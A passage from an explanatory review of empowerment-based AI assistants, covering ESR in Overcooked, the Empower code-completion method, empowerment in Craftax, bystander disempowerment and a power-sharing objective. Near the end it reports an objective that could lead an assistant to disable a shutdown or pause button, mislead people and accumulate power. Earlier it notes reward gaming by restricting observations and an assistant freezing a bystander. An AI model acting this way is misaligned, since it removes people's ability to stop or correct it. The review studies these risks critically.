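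Myers and colleagues ran two ablations in the same gridworld, each removing part of the method. Leaving the assistant's action out of the representations slowed learning, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including the action makes true futures easier to recognise and the estimate less noisy. In the other ablation, they set the discount factor of the assistant's policy to 0 instead of 0.9, so the assistant always took the action that was most empowering at that moment. It did far worse, presumably because moving a block out of the way can take several steps before it helps anyone. They didn't report values above 0.9, so the experiment can't show whether planning further ahead would again cause the kind of obstruction that Franzmeyer and colleagues found.

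The larger test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks sharing a small kitchen put ingredients in a pot, cook soup and serve it. A network trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the human. The table gives the average scores, with the reported margins of error.

| Kitchen | Random assistant | AvE | Reward inference | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
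| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |

ESR had the highest score in all three kitchens, beating the random assistant by 32, 21 and 40 per cent. The evidence is strongest for Cramped Room, which had 15 seeds and a lead over random of more than five times the margin of error. Coordination Ring had only five seeds. The paper doesn't report how many seeds Asymmetric Advantages had, and the lead there was little more than twice the margin of error.

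The 40 per cent gain in Coordination Ring is also small in absolute terms. A delivered soup is normally worth 20 points, so if the scores follow that scale, the average rose from about 0.3 soups per game to 0.4.

The other methods are weak baselines. Reward inference did about as well as random help in two kitchens and much worse in the third. AvE scored 5.13 in Cramped Room, where random help scored 69.26, so it badly hindered its partner. The table has no assistant trained on the true score, so it doesn't show how much of the possible help ESR provided. The failure of one reward-inference method also doesn't show that inferring goals can't scale, since Laidlaw and colleagues made it work in their Minecraft-like game.

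Myers and colleagues describe Overcooked as an image-based environment, but each agent receives a grid of numbers instead of a picture of the kitchen. They used the version of the game in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software package for training several agents together. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) explains that the grid in that version has 26 layers of mostly zeros, with ones marking features of the kitchen. A kitchen of five cells by four would give 520 zeros and ones, while a picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values. ESR adds each agent's action as further layers. The networks process this grid as they would an image, but they don't have to learn what an onion looks like. The results therefore show that ESR can handle more complicated worlds than AvE could, but they don't show that it works from camera images.

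In one example from Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot, then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that following the human's lead gives the human's action more impact. Filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner, but the assistant's reward depends on how much the human's choice affects what happens later, and a poor choice can have as much effect as a good one.

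ESR also had information it might lack outside a simulation. It saw every action the human took, and both agents saw the whole state. Myers and colleagues list both as limitations. They warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might learn to raise its reward that way without helping. ESR also has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, who would have to put up with its early mistakes.

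Every experiment paired one assistant with one simulated human, although Du and colleagues had tested AvE with real people. Some of the researchers who ran these experiments later conducted a study with 18 people for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which applied empowerment to coding assistants.

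## Coding assistants, larger worlds and bystanders

A code-completion tool reads what a programmer has typed and suggests what could come next. If it suggests too much, it makes decisions that the programmer wanted to make, such as which algorithm to use, and the programmer has to read and delete the extra code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes Empower, a method that trains a language model to fill in the predictable text and stop before the next decision.

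### Stopping before the next decision

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To make a training example, the researchers cut a program off at some point and have a language model estimate how likely the rest of it was. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation) < η,

where P is the probability of all its tokens in sequence and η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, P must stay above about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, and the fourth lowers it to 0.55. The example therefore ends after the third token and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The assistant learns to reproduce such continuations through supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired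 output.

The estimating model is given the code so far but not the problem the program should solve. The assistant will stop at a line that is hard for the model to predict, even if a programmer who has read the problem is certain what the line should be.

The researchers connect their rule to effective empowerment, which is at most the entropy of the programmer's next piece of text. −log₂ P is a rough estimate of this entropy from a single sample. A low value suggests that the programmer would gain little influence by typing the text themselves. Unlike ESR, the calculation covers only one step, after which the program still shows exactly what the programmer typed, so the measure is the same as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice. Every unpredictable token counts as influence, so a choice between two variable names can count as much as a choice between two algorithms.

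Empower also replaces reinforcement learning's trial and error with training on a fixed collection of programs. The assistant has no reason to confuse the programmer, as in the signpost example, because confusion can't change programs that are already written. But it also can't discover help that becomes useful later, such as a program structure that leaves more room for changes.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

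The method is meant for human-written text, but in these experiments language models wrote the training text. They wrote one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the researchers kept the incorrect solutions too. In the first test, a larger language model played the programmer. In each round it accepted or rejected a suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test, over 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The standard errors are between one and about two percentage points.

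| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

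Empower had the highest pass rate in every row of the table. Its average gain over the fine-tuned baseline was 117 per cent with the Gemma programmer and 98 per cent with the Llama one. The researchers originally reported an average gain of 192 per cent, but only one pairing comes close to that, and the figure isn't in the abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* published at ICML in 2026. The baseline was also weak, since it did no better than the untrained model in most rows. Empower's gain over the untrained model ranges from 19 to 175 per cent.

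The simulation favoured cautious assistants because the simulated programmer could not change code once it was in place, so one accepted bug could ruin a solution that a real programmer would have repaired. The results also include no score for the simulated programmer working alone, so they rank the assistants without showing whether any of them helped.

The second test had 18 human participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions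 more relevant, but this result is not statistically significant.

Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's. But Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant made 333, so people accepted an average of roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and people later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Participants preferred Empower, but the researchers report no figures on whether it helped anyone solve the problem.

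This preference fits the idea of leaving decisions to the programmer, but people may simply dislike reading long suggestions that turn out to be wrong. After a pilot, the researchers set η to 4, which lets a continuation run until its probability falls to about 0.06, so all four tokens in the earlier example would pass. The assistant that people liked was therefore much less strict about stopping at decisions than the one in the simulations. The study also didn't include an ordinary model that stopped when its own confidence dropped as a baseline, so it can't separate the benefit of Empower's training from that of a simple confidence rule.

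### Empowerment in a larger world

Empower can handle realistic text because it avoids most of the calculation of empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the maximum in the definition of empowerment and estimates a lower bound on empowerment. The agent learns a set of skills, or different ways of behaving, and a classifier predicts from the outcome which skill the agent used. If eight equally likely skills lead from one spot to eight recognisable outcomes, empowerment there is at least 3 bits. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go where many distinct skills are available.

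The method was tested in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent observes 1,345 numbers and has 17 actions. After a billion training steps without reward from the game, it reached seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without that reward. Some agents built shelters out of plants and crafting tables early in training.

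This is a much larger world than the grids and kitchens of the earlier experiments, but the agent was increasing its own empowerment. An assistant would need to estimate what another person can do, and it can't learn this by practising the skills itself.

The researchers also had to choose which variables to include when measuring empowerment. In Craftax-Classic they included only the agent's inventory, because an agent that valued control over its health might learn a skill for losing health. This choice can change an agent's behaviour, as it did in another test, where a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered all 42 variables, including its joints, but went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position. Choosing variables is less specific than naming a goal, but it still requires a judgement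 about what matters, and an assistant's designers would have to make that judgement for someone else.

### What happens to bystanders

Craftax-Classic has one player, whereas homes and workplaces usually contain several people. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, raised the problem for caregiving, where a device that gives one person more control may take control away from a relative or carer. In the longer study *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

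D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later moments discounted. The bystander is disempowered if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

The test worlds were 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The assisted agent and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. The program that generated the grids boxed the assisted agent in at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore had a reason to move boxes, and moving them could block the bystander's clear route. The table shows the share of grids in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 grids per row.

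| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but their rates need a baseline. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50 per cent. Most of the rates are near or below that level, and only the 96 per cent rate is far above it. The rates also don't show how much empowerment the bystanders lost.

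Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline. In one grid the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the assisted agent. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, but the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. In one of the clearer cases, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

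The two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. With goal inference, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the assisted agent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the inferred goal. They argue that an assistant using the empowerment objective gains less from preventing interference because its empowerment estimate already allows for it by assuming that the bystander moves at random.

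If that explanation is right, the bystander remained free because the assistant's estimate was crude. An empowerment-maximising assistant with a better model of the bystander could predict that the bystander was about to block a corridor, and might then have a reason to freeze it. The goal-inference assistant may also have been given the assisted agent's goal instead of having to infer it, because an appendix lists that goal among its observations. The comparison still shows that the assistant's objective, as well as the layout, affects what happens to bystanders.

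A possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both agents' empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 other layouts, in which agents had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the assisted agent's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the assisted agent collected significantly less. The researchers chose to weight both agents equally, and note that the problem itself does not determine whom to prioritise.

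### Sharing power among many people

A plain sum also ignores how evenly people share the total. Giving one person 3 bits and another 0 scores the same as giving each of them 1.5. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that prefers the even split. It starts from each person's individual power,

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals and C is the probability that the person would reach a goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that someone can reach with certainty and without delay are worth 1 bit, while four goals that they reach half the time are worth 0.

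This measure needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them, but not a guess about which goal anyone has. Useless switches don't increase it unless the list includes their settings. The choice of goals therefore matters, and Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues are studying how an assistant could exploit the list.

The power of everyone at one moment is then

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, the even split scores 0.5 and the uneven one −0.17. Heitzig and Potham prove that at this setting, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. Gains to two others can, if each of them goes from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person against gains to a thousand others requires ξ to be about 10, and at such values the measure depends almost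 entirely on whoever has the least power.

The formula also treats everyone alike, so a person who buys an assistant with this objective gets no more weight than a passer-by. Yang and colleagues' joint experiment, in which the assisted agent did worse, suggests that buyers may not like this. The formula also leaves open who belongs in the sum, a problem that Heitzig and Potham acknowledge for very large settings.

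Their full objective adds preferences for steady power over time and for less uncertainty, and they work out its effects in small models. An assistant that maximised Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment would offer someone as many options as possible, whereas theirs stops at about six for a moderately error-prone person, because more would cause too many mistakes. In one model, if a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and delay does little harm, the assistant's best policy is to ask for confirmation once before obeying.

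*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the first version of the proposal, contains the only learning experiment. In all five training runs, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that a simulated person could pass. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment did not test how the objective divides power among people.

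Heitzig and Potham also list incentives they consider less desirable. An assistant might mislead people about each other's intentions if accurate beliefs would make them coordinate badly. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might also disable a pause button.

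Heitzig and Potham argue that these effects may not be bad, because they occur only when they increase human power as measured by the objective. This argument is least reassuring for the pause button. In their model, the more the assistant's help adds to a person's power, the less likely the assistant is to allow a pause. The assistant estimates this contribution itself, so one that overestimates it is more likely to disable the button people would need to stop it.
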